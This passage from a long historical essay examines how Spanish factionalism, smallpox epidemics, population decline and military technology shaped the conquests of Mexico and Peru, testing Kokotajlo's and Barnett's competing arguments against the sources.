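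Paullu exploited the Spanish quarrels better than anyone. He helped Almagro defeat Alonso de Alvarado in 1537, in a battle that killed 91 of the men Alvarado had marched from Hatun Xauxa. He changed sides after Almagro's defeat and died rich in Cuzco with an encomienda, but he gained this position by serving whichever Spaniards were winning. Manco tried once more in the 1540s, when he sheltered fugitives from Almagro's faction who could teach his men to ride and use Spanish weapons. The fugitives murdered him, expecting the Crown to pardon them.

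That expectation largely answers Kokotajlo. Cortés and Narváez, like Almagro and the Pizarros, were competing for offices, land and labor that only the Spanish king could confirm. A Spaniard who lost could join the winner or petition the court. One who helped a Mexica or Inca ruler expel the other Spaniards would have given up the reward he had come for. Kokotajlo presumed that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered, and their shared dependence on the Crown suggests one of those ways.

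Local leaders had nothing comparable to hold them together. A Huanca lord or a disappointed Inca prince could hope for a better position under the Spaniards than under Manco. Once Spaniards held encomiendas, their quarrels divided Andean communities too. Flores Núñez finds that in the revolts before 1553, Andeans fought on both sides, depending on which encomendero controlled them.

### Pizarro against a united empire

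Without the civil war, Pizarro would still have found people who resented Inca rule. The Cañari and Chachapoya had resisted conquest before Huáscar and Atahualpa were rivals, and the Huanca fought Manco after both were dead. Pizarro might also have captured a ruler whom the whole empire obeyed, and such a hostage could have been more valuable. But no defeated royal faction would have welcomed the Spanish in Cuzco, and the armies of Chalcuchima and Quizquiz would have been free to fight them instead of occupying hostile provinces.

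Manco's rising of 1536 is the closest test of how the Spaniards would have fared against a united empire. Manco never controlled the whole empire, and years of war and disease had weakened the part he did control. By then the Spaniards had well over 1,000 men in the region, a port at Lima and experienced allies, yet they nearly lost Cuzco. Pizarro's original company of 168, with only one small coastal town to support it, would have been far worse off against a ruler who held the north, the south and all three veteran armies.

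Pizarro's company would therefore probably have failed against a united empire, though a larger expedition might have succeeded later. The argument from the conquests requires the claim that the conquerors could have won without a civil war, and this claim is much weaker for Peru than for Mexico.

Pizarro did not plan to arrive during the war between the brothers. On his second voyage he had seen Tumbes as a prosperous Inca port. He began to learn about the war only when he returned in 1532, with a license to conquer, and found the port in ruins.

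## Smallpox and the collapse of population

Smallpox reached Mexico in the middle of the war and may have helped decide it. Over the next hundred years, repeated epidemics and harsh colonial rule destroyed most of the Indigenous population of Mexico and Peru. Popular accounts often attribute the whole century's death toll to a few years of fighting.

A virgin-soil epidemic is an outbreak among people with no previous exposure to the disease. The Mexican outbreak of 1520 is the best-documented early case in the Americas, though specialists disagree about how many people it killed. The evidence that an epidemic struck Peru before Pizarro arrived is much weaker.

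### The epidemic of 1520

Smallpox came ashore with Narváez's fleet. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a royal judge who sailed with it, reported to King Charles on 30 August 1520 that Indigenous people from Cuba had carried the disease to the island of Cozumel and then to the mainland. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1995) points out that most historians have overlooked this report. In a more familiar account, an enslaved African man in Narváez's company brought the disease. Historians agree that it arrived in April or May 1520, about a year after Cortés landed.

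The disease spread slowly inland, taking until about September to cover the 150 miles to Tlaxcala.

| Date | The war | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| September 1519 | Tlaxcala allies with Cortés | Not yet in Mexico |
| April–May 1520 | Narváez lands and Cortés defeats him | Breaks out near the coast |
| 30 June 1520 | The Mexica drive the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan | Spreading slowly inland |
| September–October 1520 | Cortés rebuilds his force | Reaches Tenochtitlan |
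| Late November or early December 1520 | Cuauhtémoc succeeds as Mexica ruler | Kills his predecessor, then subsides in the city |
| 31 December 1520 | The coalition enters Texcoco | Many local warriors are still recovering |
| Late May 1521 | The siege begins | Over in the city for more than five months |

The Nahua elders who described the epidemic for the Florentine Codex said it lasted sixty days in Tenochtitlan. People covered in pustules lay in their houses, unable to turn over without crying out. Many starved because nobody was well enough to feed them. Some survivors went blind, and the elders said the disease greatly weakened the Mexica warriors. It then spread towards Chalco.

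The most important Mexica victim was Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's brother, who had led the city when it expelled the Spaniards. He died after ruling for eighty days. Smallpox also killed his young son, several lords of Chalco and two rulers of Cuauhtitlan, a town north of the lake. On Cortés's side it killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had argued most forcefully for sheltering the Spaniards after their defeat. Tlaxcala had already decided to shelter them by the time he died, so his death did not endanger the alliance.

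Cortés told the king that many chieftains were dying and that their people wanted him to choose the successors. This claim was convenient, because he had no authority to appoint rulers and needed to justify having done so. But he did install Maxixcatzin's young son as ruler in Tlaxcala. Smallpox therefore gave Cortés a chance to increase his influence over his allies, and it also killed an experienced Mexica war leader.

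### Brooks and McCaa on the death toll

In 1993 the historian Francis Brooks argued that there was no catastrophe in 1520, only "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe". In his view, later chroniclers copied the story of mass death from the Franciscan friar Motolinía, who had modeled it on the ten plagues of Egypt. He also denied that any source gave smallpox as the cause of Cuitláhuac's death.

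McCaa began with some sympathy for this argument and lost it as he read more widely. Several witnesses could not have copied Motolinía. Ayllón wrote in 1520, before the friar had reached Mexico. The Italian chronicler Peter Martyr, who died in 1526, recorded that smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, and Nahuatl annals also attribute his death to the pustules. These annals list the main events of each year, and several include smallpox as a leading entry for 1520. One from the district of Tepeaca mentions the epidemic but omits the Spanish conquest.

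Brooks had also relied on a corrupt text. The Mexican scholar Edmundo O'Gorman showed in 1982 that the history printed under Motolinía's name was a careless abridgment of an earlier work, probably made in Spain by someone who knew no Nahuatl. The abridgment reports that more than half the people died in most provinces, but in the earlier work Motolinía wrote that half died in some provinces and somewhat fewer in others.

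One conquistador, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, estimated that smallpox killed more than a quarter of the population, including many warriors and captains whom the Spaniards would otherwise have had to fight. This admission carries some weight because it made his own service look easier when he was asking the Crown for a reward. McCaa concludes that the true share was between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the middle at about 30%, though he stresses that nobody can measure it.

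Smallpox was fairly mild in Spain but could kill on this scale in Mexico because adults and children there fell ill together. Nearly every Spaniard had the disease in childhood, and survivors were immune for life. If children made up a third of the population, the same risk of death per patient would produce three times as many deaths in Mexico, and the lack of anyone to bring food and water would add to that number.

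Nursing can greatly reduce deaths from smallpox. In an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99, 24 of the 421 patients who accepted care died, or about 6%. In a smaller settlement that refused care, the death rate was 74%. The two groups chose whether to accept care, so they may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very wide.

Genetic evidence published in July 2026 suggests that Brooks may have been right about Europe but wrong about Mexico. Researchers recovered smallpox DNA from two of thirteen people in an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile, a woman in her early thirties and a man of about 18 to 20. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) describes these as the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas. The virus belonged to an extinct branch of the European family. Zimmer (2026), in The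 New York Times, explains that smallpox had been losing genes for centuries and may have become deadlier in the process. The sixteenth-century strains may therefore have been milder than later ones. Shigeki Nakagome, a geneticist on the project, told Zimmer that even a milder virus would have done great damage among people with no previous exposure to it.

The Chilean samples cannot show which strain reached Mexico in 1520. Live Science's *500-year-old Inca mummies prove that European colonists brought devastating smallpox* reports that the samples could come from any time between 1492 and 1631, so they also cannot date the first outbreak in the Andes.

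### What killed Huayna Capac?

Many histories state as fact that smallpox traveled overland ahead of the Spaniards and killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac in the 1520s. It then supposedly killed his heir and so caused the succession war. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2004) calls the documentary evidence for any smallpox epidemic in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". That evidence is mostly short passages in chronicles, few of which clearly state that Huayna Capac died of smallpox.

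Some chroniclers named smallpox, while others wrote of measles or fevers. Martínez Castilla (2020), in *Ao germe o que é do germe*, quotes an Andean account that blames both measles and smallpox and says the frightened ruler hid inside a rock and died there. Some researchers have proposed bartonellosis, a disease native to the Andes and carried by sand flies. It causes fever and, later, skin eruptions that a Spaniard could have mistaken for smallpox.

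Smallpox certainly reached the Inca royal family at some point. A description from June 1565 of Titu Cusi Yupanqui, one of the sons of Manco who ruled at Vilcabamba, mentions smallpox scars on his face. He was about forty by then, and the description does not show when he caught the disease.

Skeletal evidence is also inconclusive. At Huanchaco, on the north coast of Peru, archaeologists found damage typical of smallpox on the bones of two small children in a colonial church cemetery. According to Live Science's *Skeletons of Incan kids buried 500 years ago found marred with smallpox*, the study attributes the disease's arrival there to Pizarro's men in the late 1530s. If so, it arrived after the capture of Atahualpa, too late to have helped cause the civil war. Khrystyne Tschinkel, who diagnosed the children, said in *Telltale DNA*, an article by the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease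 research center CIDRAP, that she found it odd that archaeologists had not located the millions of people who supposedly died in the region's epidemics.

Huayna Capac and his heir died close together, so an epidemic remains likely. Which disease it was affects how much luck Pizarro needed. If it was smallpox, contact with Europeans had begun to disrupt the empire before he arrived, and later invaders could have expected something similar. If it was a local disease, the Spaniards played no part in causing the succession crisis, and Pizarro was lucky to arrive when he did.

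### How many people lived in Mexico in 1519?

No census of Mexico survives from before the conquest, so every total for 1519 is estimated from later or partial records. McCaa's *Demographic Disaster in Mexico* compares the best-known estimates. The table below gives those for all of Mexico except Yucatán, Chiapas and the far north, along with the decline calculated from each pair of totals.

| Scholar | Decline | Population in 1519 | Population in 1595 |
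|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Borah | 92–95% | 18–30 million | 1.4 million |
| Cook and Simpson | 71–80% | 10.5 million | 2.1–3.0 million |
| Mendizábal | 71% | 8.2 million | 2.4 million |
| Zambardino | 66–89% | 5–10 million | 1.1–1.7 million |
| Aguirre Beltrán | 56% | 4.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Rosenblat | 22% | 4.5 million | 3.5 million |

Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, who worked at Berkeley, started from records of the tribute that towns paid. In simplified form, their method was:

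population = (tribute paid ÷ tribute per household) × people per household ÷ share of households that paid

Each of the three conversions needs an assumption, and the errors multiply. If each could raise or lower the total by 25%, the final estimate could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.95 times the true figure. Borah acknowledged that scholars could probably hope only for the right order of magnitude. Other writers often cite his and Cook's estimate of 25.2 million but seldom give their full range of 18 to 30 million.

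Ángel Rosenblat, an Argentine linguist, started from counts that a royal chronicler had compiled by about 1570 and estimated the earlier population by judging what seemed reasonable. His appendix lists no source for Mexico from before 1570. He wrote that a higher starting figure would require killing on a scale he could not accept, but this objection overlooks deaths from disease. The small decline he estimated also conflicts with his own main source, because the chronicler wrote that the people of many provinces had almost died out.

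Other scholars have worked on smaller areas, where they need fewer assumptions. William Sanders combined excavations with tribute lists and estimated that the population of the Valley of Mexico fell from between 1.0 and 1.2 million to about 100,000. George Kubler compared counts for 128 towns at different dates and found a drop of about half. He left out towns that had disappeared, so his figure understates the loss.

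High population estimates remain common. Rebecca Storey finds that recent figures for Mesoamerica, a region that also includes part of Central America, range from 16 million to nearly 30 million. Discover's *Megadeath in Mexico* gives 22 million people in 1519 and 2 million by the end of the century, a fall of 91%. Borah thought the Americas as a whole might have held more than 100 million.

The size of the population in 1519 is still uncertain, but every scholar in the table except Rosenblat found that it fell by more than half.

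### The epidemics of 1545 and 1576

Most of this decline came after the war. If the 1520 epidemic killed 30 of every 100 people in central Mexico and only 20 remained in 1595, then the population fell from 70 to 20, or by 71%, in the decades after the epidemic.

Measles broke out in 1531 and smallpox returned in 1538, but the worst later epidemics came in 1545 and 1576. Sahagún, the friar who compiled the Florentine Codex, said he buried 10,000 people in Tlatelolco, the city next to Tenochtitlan, during the 1545 epidemic and then caught the disease himself. In November 1576, as people again died around him, he feared that the Indigenous population would disappear within months.

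McCaa thinks both later epidemics probably killed a larger share of the population than smallpox had in 1520. Smallpox may still have killed more people, because there were more people to catch it. The Tlaxcalan historian Muñoz Camargo made this argument in the 1580s.

Nahuas called the disease of 1545 and 1576 cocoliztli, a general word for pestilence. Teaching material from Virginia Tech describes it as probably a hemorrhagic fever, which causes internal bleeding, though the exact diagnosis is unknown. Another candidate is enteric fever, an illness like typhoid. In 2018 Åshild Vågene and colleagues reported DNA from the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* in people from a cemetery linked to the 1545 epidemic. Its presence in some victims does not prove that it caused the whole epidemic, and the team's method could not have detected RNA viruses, which cause most hemorrhagic fevers.

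### Disease and colonial rule

Disease was not the only cause of the collapse. Francisco Ceynos, a royal judge who had arrived in Mexico in 1530, wrote in 1565 that excessive taxes and mistreatment had reduced the population as much as illness had. He opposed the enslavement of Indigenous people, which gave him a reason to stress mistreatment, but he had also watched the decline for more than thirty years.

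Forced labor and heavy tribute could raise the death rate. Hungry people were less likely to survive an infection. Laborers far from home had no family to nurse them and could not plant or harvest their own fields. R. Alan Covey, a historian of the Inca conquest, told CIDRAP that such conditions helped epidemics spread. He pointed to Peruvian census records from the 1570s, which indicate that the population had fallen by about half in roughly thirty years.

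Thomas Whitmore tried to separate these causes with computer simulations of the Mexican population, using death rates from epidemics around the world. In his results, disease probably killed people faster than births could replace them, even without war or social disruption. This weakens the objection that the population would have recovered between outbreaks. But many of the epidemics he drew on must have struck people who were poor, displaced or badly fed, so he could not fully separate the effects of disease from those conditions. McCaa gives disease the leading role but argues that nobody can understand its effects without considering the forced migration, enslavement and labor demands that came with it. He considers deaths in battle a minor cause, except in places such as Tenochtitlan and Cholula.

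### Barnett against Kokotajlo

Matthew Barnett objected to Kokotajlo's post in 2020, arguing that disease, rather than technology or strategy, explained the Spanish victories. He wrote that a country that had lost 90% of its people would hardly remain a civilization. Its chain of command would have collapsed, many survivors would be disabled, and people who did not understand the disease would blame one another for it. He suggested that an Inca expedition might have conquered Madrid in those conditions. He thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics rather than small advantages in weapons or cunning.

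Kokotajlo replied that the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. If a conqueror could defeat a society 10,000 times its size, a 90% loss would reduce the ratio to 1,000, which he found almost as alarming. Another reader, Alexis, pointed out that Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed about how much power a society loses when it loses 90% of its people. Kokotajlo assumed about 90%, while Barnett thought it might be 99.9%, which would reduce the ratio from 10,000 to 10.

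Kokotajlo and Barnett were both arguing about a death toll that was not reached during the wars. Kokotajlo noticed this later in the exchange and suggested that about half of the population had died at the time. Half is the upper limit of McCaa's range for 1520. Barnett also cited a claim that smallpox killed 60 to 90% of the Incas within a few years, but there is no good documentary evidence for this.

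Events in Tenochtitlan also suggest that Mexica society kept functioning after the epidemic. The Mexica chose a new ruler, sent envoys to wavering towns and offered tax relief to their tributaries. They held out under siege for about eleven weeks and routed an attacking force midway through.

Kokotajlo's other main reply was that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. The arithmetic supports him as far as numbers are concerned. Let *S* be the Spaniards, *A* their allies, *D* the defenders and *m* the share of Indigenous people on each side who die. The ratio of attackers to defenders is then

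(*S* + (1 − *m*)*A*) / ((1 − *m*)*D*) = *A*/*D* + *S* / ((1 − *m*)*D*)

The first term does not depend on *m*, and the second is tiny because there were so few Spaniards. With 900 Spaniards, 75,000 allies and 50,000 defenders, the coalition starts with 1.52 attackers per defender. If smallpox kills 30% of the Indigenous people on both sides, the ratio rises to 1.53.

The loss of leaders does not cancel out in this way. The Mexica depended heavily on one ruler, whereas Tlaxcala had four principal lords. If each leader had an independent 30% chance of dying, the chance that Tlaxcala would lose all four lords would be under 1%. The Spanish commanders were at almost no risk, since most had probably caught smallpox as children.

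The timing made the loss worse for the Mexica, because Cuauhtémoc took office just as Cortés was about to return, too late for the campaign that new rulers usually fought to reassert their authority. Subject cities already thinking of leaving now had another reason to expect a Mexica defeat. In the earlier model of city defections, raising the coalition's starting chance of winning from 20% to 30% was enough to bring over all five cities.

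The dates support Kokotajlo on one point. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala, entered Tenochtitlan and taken Moctezuma captive before smallpox reached Mexico, so disease cannot explain those successes. But the Mexica drove him out before the epidemic reached them, and he took the city only after the disease had killed Cuitláhuac. Most of the defections around the lake came between Cuitláhuac's death and the city's fall. How the war would have ended without smallpox is therefore too uncertain to justify Kokotajlo's decision to drop his caveat about chaos and disruption.

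He argued that the worst disorder in Peru had passed before Pizarro arrived. Huayna Capac had been dead for at least four years when Pizarro reached Cajamarca, so the epidemic may well have been over. But the succession war that followed his death had only just ended, and its armies still occupied hostile provinces. Barnett's emphasis on broken leadership fits Peru better than his emphasis on mass death. Kokotajlo could fairly answer that civil wars are common, but a conqueror who depends on one still has to wait for it or cause it.

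Barnett noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when Africans had long been exposed to Old World diseases. But tropical diseases killed European soldiers there, which could also explain the delay. Kokotajlo pointed out that small bands of adventurers did not take over Europe after the Black Death of the fourteenth century. This is good evidence that mass death alone does not let outsiders take over a country, but it is weaker evidence about Mexico, because Europe did not face immune invaders with local allies.

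Disease may have helped the Spaniards more in keeping power than in winning it. Equal losses among Indigenous people barely changed the balance between the coalition and Tenochtitlan, but they strengthened the Spaniards relative to everyone else, including their allies. The 900 Spaniards had 75,000 allies who might later turn on them, or 83 for each Spaniard. An 80% fall in the allied population would reduce that number to 17, even if no more settlers came from Spain. Kokotajlo predicted this effect before he read Prescott and then largely abandoned the idea, but the population figures suggest that his prediction was right.

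## What steel, horses, guns and brigantines did

A few dozen Spanish horsemen supported by foot soldiers could beat armies many times their size on open, level ground, but the same kind of force could lose badly on causeways, in city streets and in mountain gorges. Technology's contribution to the conquests therefore depended on where the two sides fought and how quickly the Spaniards' opponents learned to choose the terrain.

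### Steel, obsidian and cotton

Mexica warriors fought at close quarters with the macuahuitl, a wooden club edged with blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass. The blades were extremely sharp, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that the club could cut off a horse's head. But obsidian chipped or shattered against steel, and a warrior needed room to swing the club. A Spanish sword could thrust as well as slash, and it stayed usable through a long fight.

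Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* (1992) gives more weight to formations than to blades. It cites Hassig's estimate that Aztec clubmen stood about six feet apart. Spanish swordsmen fought shoulder to shoulder behind their shields. If each took up three feet, two Spaniards faced every clubman along the front, however many warriors stood behind him. Hassig thinks spearmen may have filled the gaps, which would reduce this advantage. The Spaniards feared breaking formation. Díaz wrote that any soldier who left the ranks to chase an enemy captain risked an immediate wound.

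Steel helmets and breastplates stopped most arrows, darts and sling stones. Few conquistadors owned a full suit of armor, and many in Mexico switched to the local quilted cotton, which was lighter and cooler. Inca soldiers wore cotton armor too, and fought with slings, spears and clubs headed with stone or metal. Spanish armor made these weapons less effective, but TheCollector's *The Inca Empire*, a popular history article, overstates this when it claims they became "almost entirely ineffective". In 1536 Juan Pizarro, one of Francisco's brothers, attacked the fortress above Cuzco without a helmet because of an earlier jaw wound, and a stone from the walls fatally injured him. His death suggests that Inca stones were still dangerous to anyone without a helmet.

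An older explanation for the Spaniards' success in close combat is that Mexica warriors tried to capture opponents for sacrifice instead of killing them. Kokotajlo repeated it when he listed the Aztecs' mistakes. Martin argues in *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire* that the demand for captives was too small to affect how the Mexica fought, because rituals needed only a few victims and an army would capture that many in the normal course of a battle.

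### Horses on open ground

Horsemen made up about 3% of the soldiers who landed with Cortés and just under 10% of his Spaniards two years later. Horsemen made up more than a third of the company that captured Atahualpa.

At Cintla, in Tabasco, thirteen horsemen helped rout a very large army in March 1519 by attacking it while it was fighting the Spanish infantry. Daniel calls cavalry the "arm of decision" in Mexico, a role it had already lost in Europe, where trained infantry with pikes could stop a charge. In a book published in the year Tenochtitlan fell, Machiavelli recommended no more than 300 horsemen for a regiment of 6,000. Horses were more effective in Mexico because nobody there had needed to train men to stand against them.

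Fear of the unfamiliar horses soon faded. The Tlaxcalans killed two in their first clash with Cortés. After that, the horses were valuable for their weight and speed, which let a small group of riders break through a line, turn and charge it again from behind.

The Mexica dug pits to trap horses and also fought cavalry with pikes. At Xochimilco in April 1521, warriors massed near a bridge used improvised pikes to stop a cavalry charge, and they dragged Cortés from his horse. Spanish infantry and Indigenous allies rescued him. Local craftsmen could make good pikes. In 1520 Cortés had ordered copper-tipped ones from the Chinantecs, a people of what is now Oaxaca, to use against Narváez's horsemen.

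Hassig argues that the Mexica did not adopt massed pikes more widely because retraining professional warriors would have taken a long time, and because men packed closely enough to stop horses would have been an easier target for guns. Warriors who spread out to avoid gunfire were more vulnerable to cavalry.

### The causeway and Otumba

Within about a week in the summer of 1520, many of the same Spaniards suffered their worst defeat in Mexico and won one of their most famous victories.

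On the night of 30 June, the Spaniards tried to leave Tenochtitlan along a causeway that the Mexica had cut in several places. Warriors in canoes attacked from both sides. The horsemen had no room to charge, and the foot soldiers could not form up. Díaz recalled that they could only keep moving and thrust at the men who tried to seize them.

Cortés reported that 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 Indigenous allies died. His secretary, Gómara, raised the figures to 450 and 4,000. Díaz counted more than 860 Spanish dead, though his total covers several days of fighting. Juan Cano, a conquistador who later married one of Moctezuma's daughters, gave the highest figures, 1,170 Spaniards and 8,000 allies. Cortés had an obvious reason to minimize a disaster under his command, and his figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 500 survivors who reached Tlaxcala.

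At Otumba the survivors had a little over twenty horses, no cannon and no usable gunpowder. Cortés put the wounded in the middle and arranged the remaining foot soldiers around them. When the opposing army closed in, the foot soldiers held their ranks and kept it occupied while horsemen in groups of five charged repeatedly through its lines. Cortés told his men to aim for the leaders. The archaeologist Brian Fagan thinks the deaths of these leaders decided the battle by discouraging the rest of their army. Hassig's explanation is that the leaders carried the standards their units followed, so a unit that lost its leader could lose its direction.

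Spanish writers claimed that the opposing army had as many as 200,000 men, which is not credible. But the Nahua elders interviewed for the Florentine Codex also described a heavy defeat. In their account, the Mexica rushed in to surround the Spaniards, who speared large numbers of them, while the Mexica who had stayed at a distance survived.

At Otumba, the Spaniards won a major battle on open ground without guns, and with fewer men and horses than they had on the causeway. Darkness and heavy baggage had also hurt them during the flight, so the comparison does not show how much the open ground helped.

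### A few slow guns

Cortés brought 13 arquebuses, 32 crossbows and 14 cannon to Mexico in 1519, according to Díaz. An arquebus took a minute or more to reload, and the gunner needed a lit cord and dry powder to fire it.

Cannon fired into a dense crowd were much more destructive, and chroniclers wrote of twenty or thirty men falling at once. *El arma naval en la conquista de Tenochtitlan* (Mira Caballos, 2021) reports that the Mexica soon noticed that the shot flew straight and at medium height. When they expected a gun to fire, some ran in zigzags and others threw themselves flat, which greatly reduced their losses. Guns still helped the Spaniards break up enemy ranks and knock down walls. Pizarro had fewer guns, and at Cajamarca their noise and surprise probably mattered more than the number of people they hit.

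By the siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had 18 cannon. He put 14 of them on ships.

### Thirteen brigantines

*Cortés Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (Fitch, 2004) explains that when Cortés first saw Tenochtitlan in 1519, he realized that its people could trap him by removing the bridges in the causeways. He had the shipwright Martín López build several small vessels on the lake. Noticonquista (2020), a history project of Mexico's national university, says that Moctezuma went hunting in them and admired how they combined sails with oars. The Mexica burned the vessels when they drove the Spaniards out.

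López began building a larger fleet in Tlaxcala that autumn. Porters brought iron fittings, sails and rigging from the ships that Cortés had disabled at Veracruz. Workers dammed a river to test whether the new vessels floated, then took them apart for the journey to Texcoco. C. Harvey Gardiner's *Naval Power in the Conquest of Mexico* (1956) reconstructs the project largely from court records and treats López as the central figure. *Masters of the Land*, a more recent article, gives the main credit to Indigenous people, who cut and shaped much of the timber, supplied pitch and probably engineered the canal that led to the lake.

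The traditional total of 400,000 days of labor for the canal is doubtful. The canal was about 2.8 kilometers long and 3.7 meters wide and deep, a volume of about 37,000 cubic meters. That works out to less than a tenth of a cubic meter per worker per day, far less than one person can dig. The builders also had to line the walls and raise embankments, but the total still looks inflated, and *Masters of the Land* notes that modern historians tend to think so too.

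Mira Caballos considers López one of many competent ship's carpenters from Seville. Survivors of Hernando de Soto's later expedition to North America also built boats to escape, so boatbuilding skills were fairly common among Spaniards in the Americas. The brigantines on the lake depended on these skills and on Indigenous labor and engineering.

Twelve of the thirteen brigantines were 11 to 12 meters long, and the flagship was slightly over 13 meters. They could float in less than a meter of water. Each carried a captain, twelve rowers, six crossbowmen and six gunners. The fleet therefore took about 325 men, roughly a third of all the Spaniards. Men were reluctant to serve because they thought rowing was dishonorable and expected to miss the plunder, so Cortés had to promise them an equal share of it.

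The fighting before Cortés's brigantines arrived shows why he needed them. In late May 1521, Spaniards attacking from Tacuba, on the western shore, met more than 2,000 Aztec canoes fitted with wooden screens to protect the crews from crossbows and guns. Eight Spaniards died, about fifty were wounded, and the force retreated. On 31 May the brigantines met another large fleet of canoes near Iztapalapa. A strong wind rose behind the brigantines and they rammed their way through, supported by thousands of canoes from Texcoco. After that, the besiegers controlled most of the lake.

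Cortés divided the brigantines among his three camps. The ships advanced beside the columns on the causeways and kept Mexica canoes away from the soldiers' flanks, where canoes had done so much damage in 1520. At night they hunted boats bringing food to the city. They played a smaller part in cutting off its water, because soldiers had already broken the aqueduct from Chapultepec and the lake was too salty to drink. Heavy rain gave the defenders some relief.

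The Mexica adapted to the ships too. They drove sharpened stakes into the shallows and zigzagged their canoes to make the gunners miss. They immobilized several ships, killed one captain and captured his ship. But they did not add it to their own fleet, and Mira Caballos cannot explain why.

Gardiner gives the ships most of the credit for the fall of Tenochtitlan, and Hassig gives it to the land forces. Mira Caballos thinks the argument is pointless because neither force would have succeeded without the other. The siege fits that view. The ships could starve the city and protect the causeways, but they could not occupy streets, and the Mexica still routed an attacking force on land a month after losing control of the lake.

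### Slopes and gorges in Peru

In the Andes, horses were most useful in wide valleys. On the march to Cuzco in 1533, Spanish horsemen rode down troops of Atahualpa's northern army near Jauja. A few weeks later, at Vilcaconga, Hernando de Soto was leading about 40 tired horsemen up a steep slope when Inca warriors charged down at them. The warriors killed five Spaniards, several with blows that split their heads. Almagro arrived during the night with more horsemen, and the Incas withdrew the next morning.

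Manco's commanders used such terrain much more systematically in 1536. When Francisco Pizarro sent columns from Lima to relieve Cuzco, the Incas let them enter narrow gorges, then blocked the way out and rolled boulders down on them. They destroyed almost all of a column of about 70 horsemen under Gonzalo de Tapia, then did the same to a force of similar size under Diego Pizarro. Between 150 and 200 Spaniards died in these ambushes and at Jauja, roughly as many as had captured Atahualpa.

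Within a few months of winning these victories in the mountains, the general Quizo Yupanqui attacked Lima, on the flat coastal plain. The Spanish had the same weapons as before, but this time their horsemen broke up his assault and killed him.

Manco chose better ground when Hernando Pizarro attacked him at Ollantaytambo in January 1537. His men shot arrows and threw stones from steep terraces, and diverted a river to flood the plain below. The horses could hardly move in the rising water, and the Spaniards retreated. Witnesses saw Manco riding a captured horse and holding a lance, little more than four years after the first Spanish horsemen reached Cajamarca.

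### Captured weapons

The Spaniards' opponents could use captured swords almost at once. Mexica captains carried some of the swords the Spaniards had lost on the causeway, and other warriors fixed blades to long poles to reach horsemen. Captured cannon were of little use without powder and trained gunners, and when the Mexica seized one during the siege, they threw it into the lake.

Horses took longer to adopt, because people had to learn to ride and breed them or keep capturing more, so a quick war favored the Spaniards. Manco had several years to learn and some Spanish prisoners to help him, and the Mapuche of southern Chile later built up a large cavalry. Tenochtitlan had less than a year between the Spaniards' flight and the siege, and smallpox struck during that time.

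### How large was the advantage?

Kokotajlo argued that the Spaniards did not need much better technology than their opponents to win. One reader objected by quoting the historian Bret Devereaux. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), which discusses a strategy game, Devereaux writes that Native American armies were "thousands of years behind" those of Old World farming societies in military technology. He points out that the most important Spanish technologies, such as horses, steel and disciplined formations, were old. A Roman or Han Chinese army, fifteen centuries earlier, would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean.

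Devereaux goes further, arguing that any one of steel, horses, ships, disease or disciplined formations would have given an Old World society advantages that were likely to prove overwhelming. His claim is more convincing for a society that could keep sending expeditions, which is the scale he had in mind. Individual campaigns do not show that any one company would win, since Spaniards with steel, horses and guns fought the Tlaxcalans to a stalemate and lost most of an army on the causeway. The age of a technology is also a poor guide to how long other people need to copy it, as Manco's use of horses shows.

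Specialists disagree about how much these weapons mattered. John Guilmartin, whose 1991 study of the Inca war Devereaux cites, gives great weight to steel and cavalry. George Raudzens (1995) doubts that military superiority explains the result. Restall puts Indigenous allies first, though among the weapons he ranks the steel sword above horses and guns. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo ranked horses first, guns fourth and ships fifth, but thought ships might deserve a higher place.

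Much of this disagreement comes from treating success in combat and success in war as the same thing. Without allies, even a huge advantage in each fight would not have won the war. Some Spaniards claimed an inflated kill ratio of 25 to 1 against the Tlaxcalans. If 900 Spaniards had fought to the death at Tenochtitlan at that ratio, they would have killed 22,500 warriors, but the city alone could probably have raised at least 37,500.

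Allies increased the Spaniards' military advantage because they could exploit the gaps that Spanish charges and guns opened in enemy lines. Daniel accepts that the Spaniards had to split the empire to win, but argues that their diplomacy would have been meaningless without success in battle. Hassig's view that the Tlaxcalans sought the alliance after seeing Spanish weapons in use supports this argument.

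Kokotajlo was therefore right that technology alone could not have conquered Mexico. He later commented that any determined city-state could have destroyed Cortés by attacking for several days, which agrees with Hassig's account of the fighting in Tlaxcala. But "not that much better" understates the Spaniards' military technology. Horses and steel gave them a very large advantage in open country, and the brigantines gave them another on the lake.

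### Five hundred warriors with Spanish equipment

Kokotajlo argued that technology does not fully explain Cortés's success. He imagined that Cortés had given 500 local warriors all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left. Kokotajlo doubted that these warriors would have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He attributed the difference to the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic cunning.

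The outcome would depend on where the 500 warriors came from. Tlaxcalans would have had an army of their own people behind them from the first day. With trained riders and gunners, Tlaxcala might well have broken the Aztec encirclement and defeated armies in the open. Taking Tenochtitlan would have been harder, since that required ships. Other cities might also have hesitated to help a powerful neighbor replace the Mexica. Warriors from a minor town would first have had to find allies, as Cortés did.

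The thought experiment also leaves out the ships that kept bringing Cortés more men, horses, weapons and powder. Local warriors would have had no such supply once he left, and no immunity to smallpox.

Kokotajlo may still be right that the 500 warriors would have failed, but that would not show that the Spaniards won through superior cunning. To test that claim, he would also have to give the warriors regular reinforcements, a shipwright and immunity to smallpox.

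## Seizing the ruler

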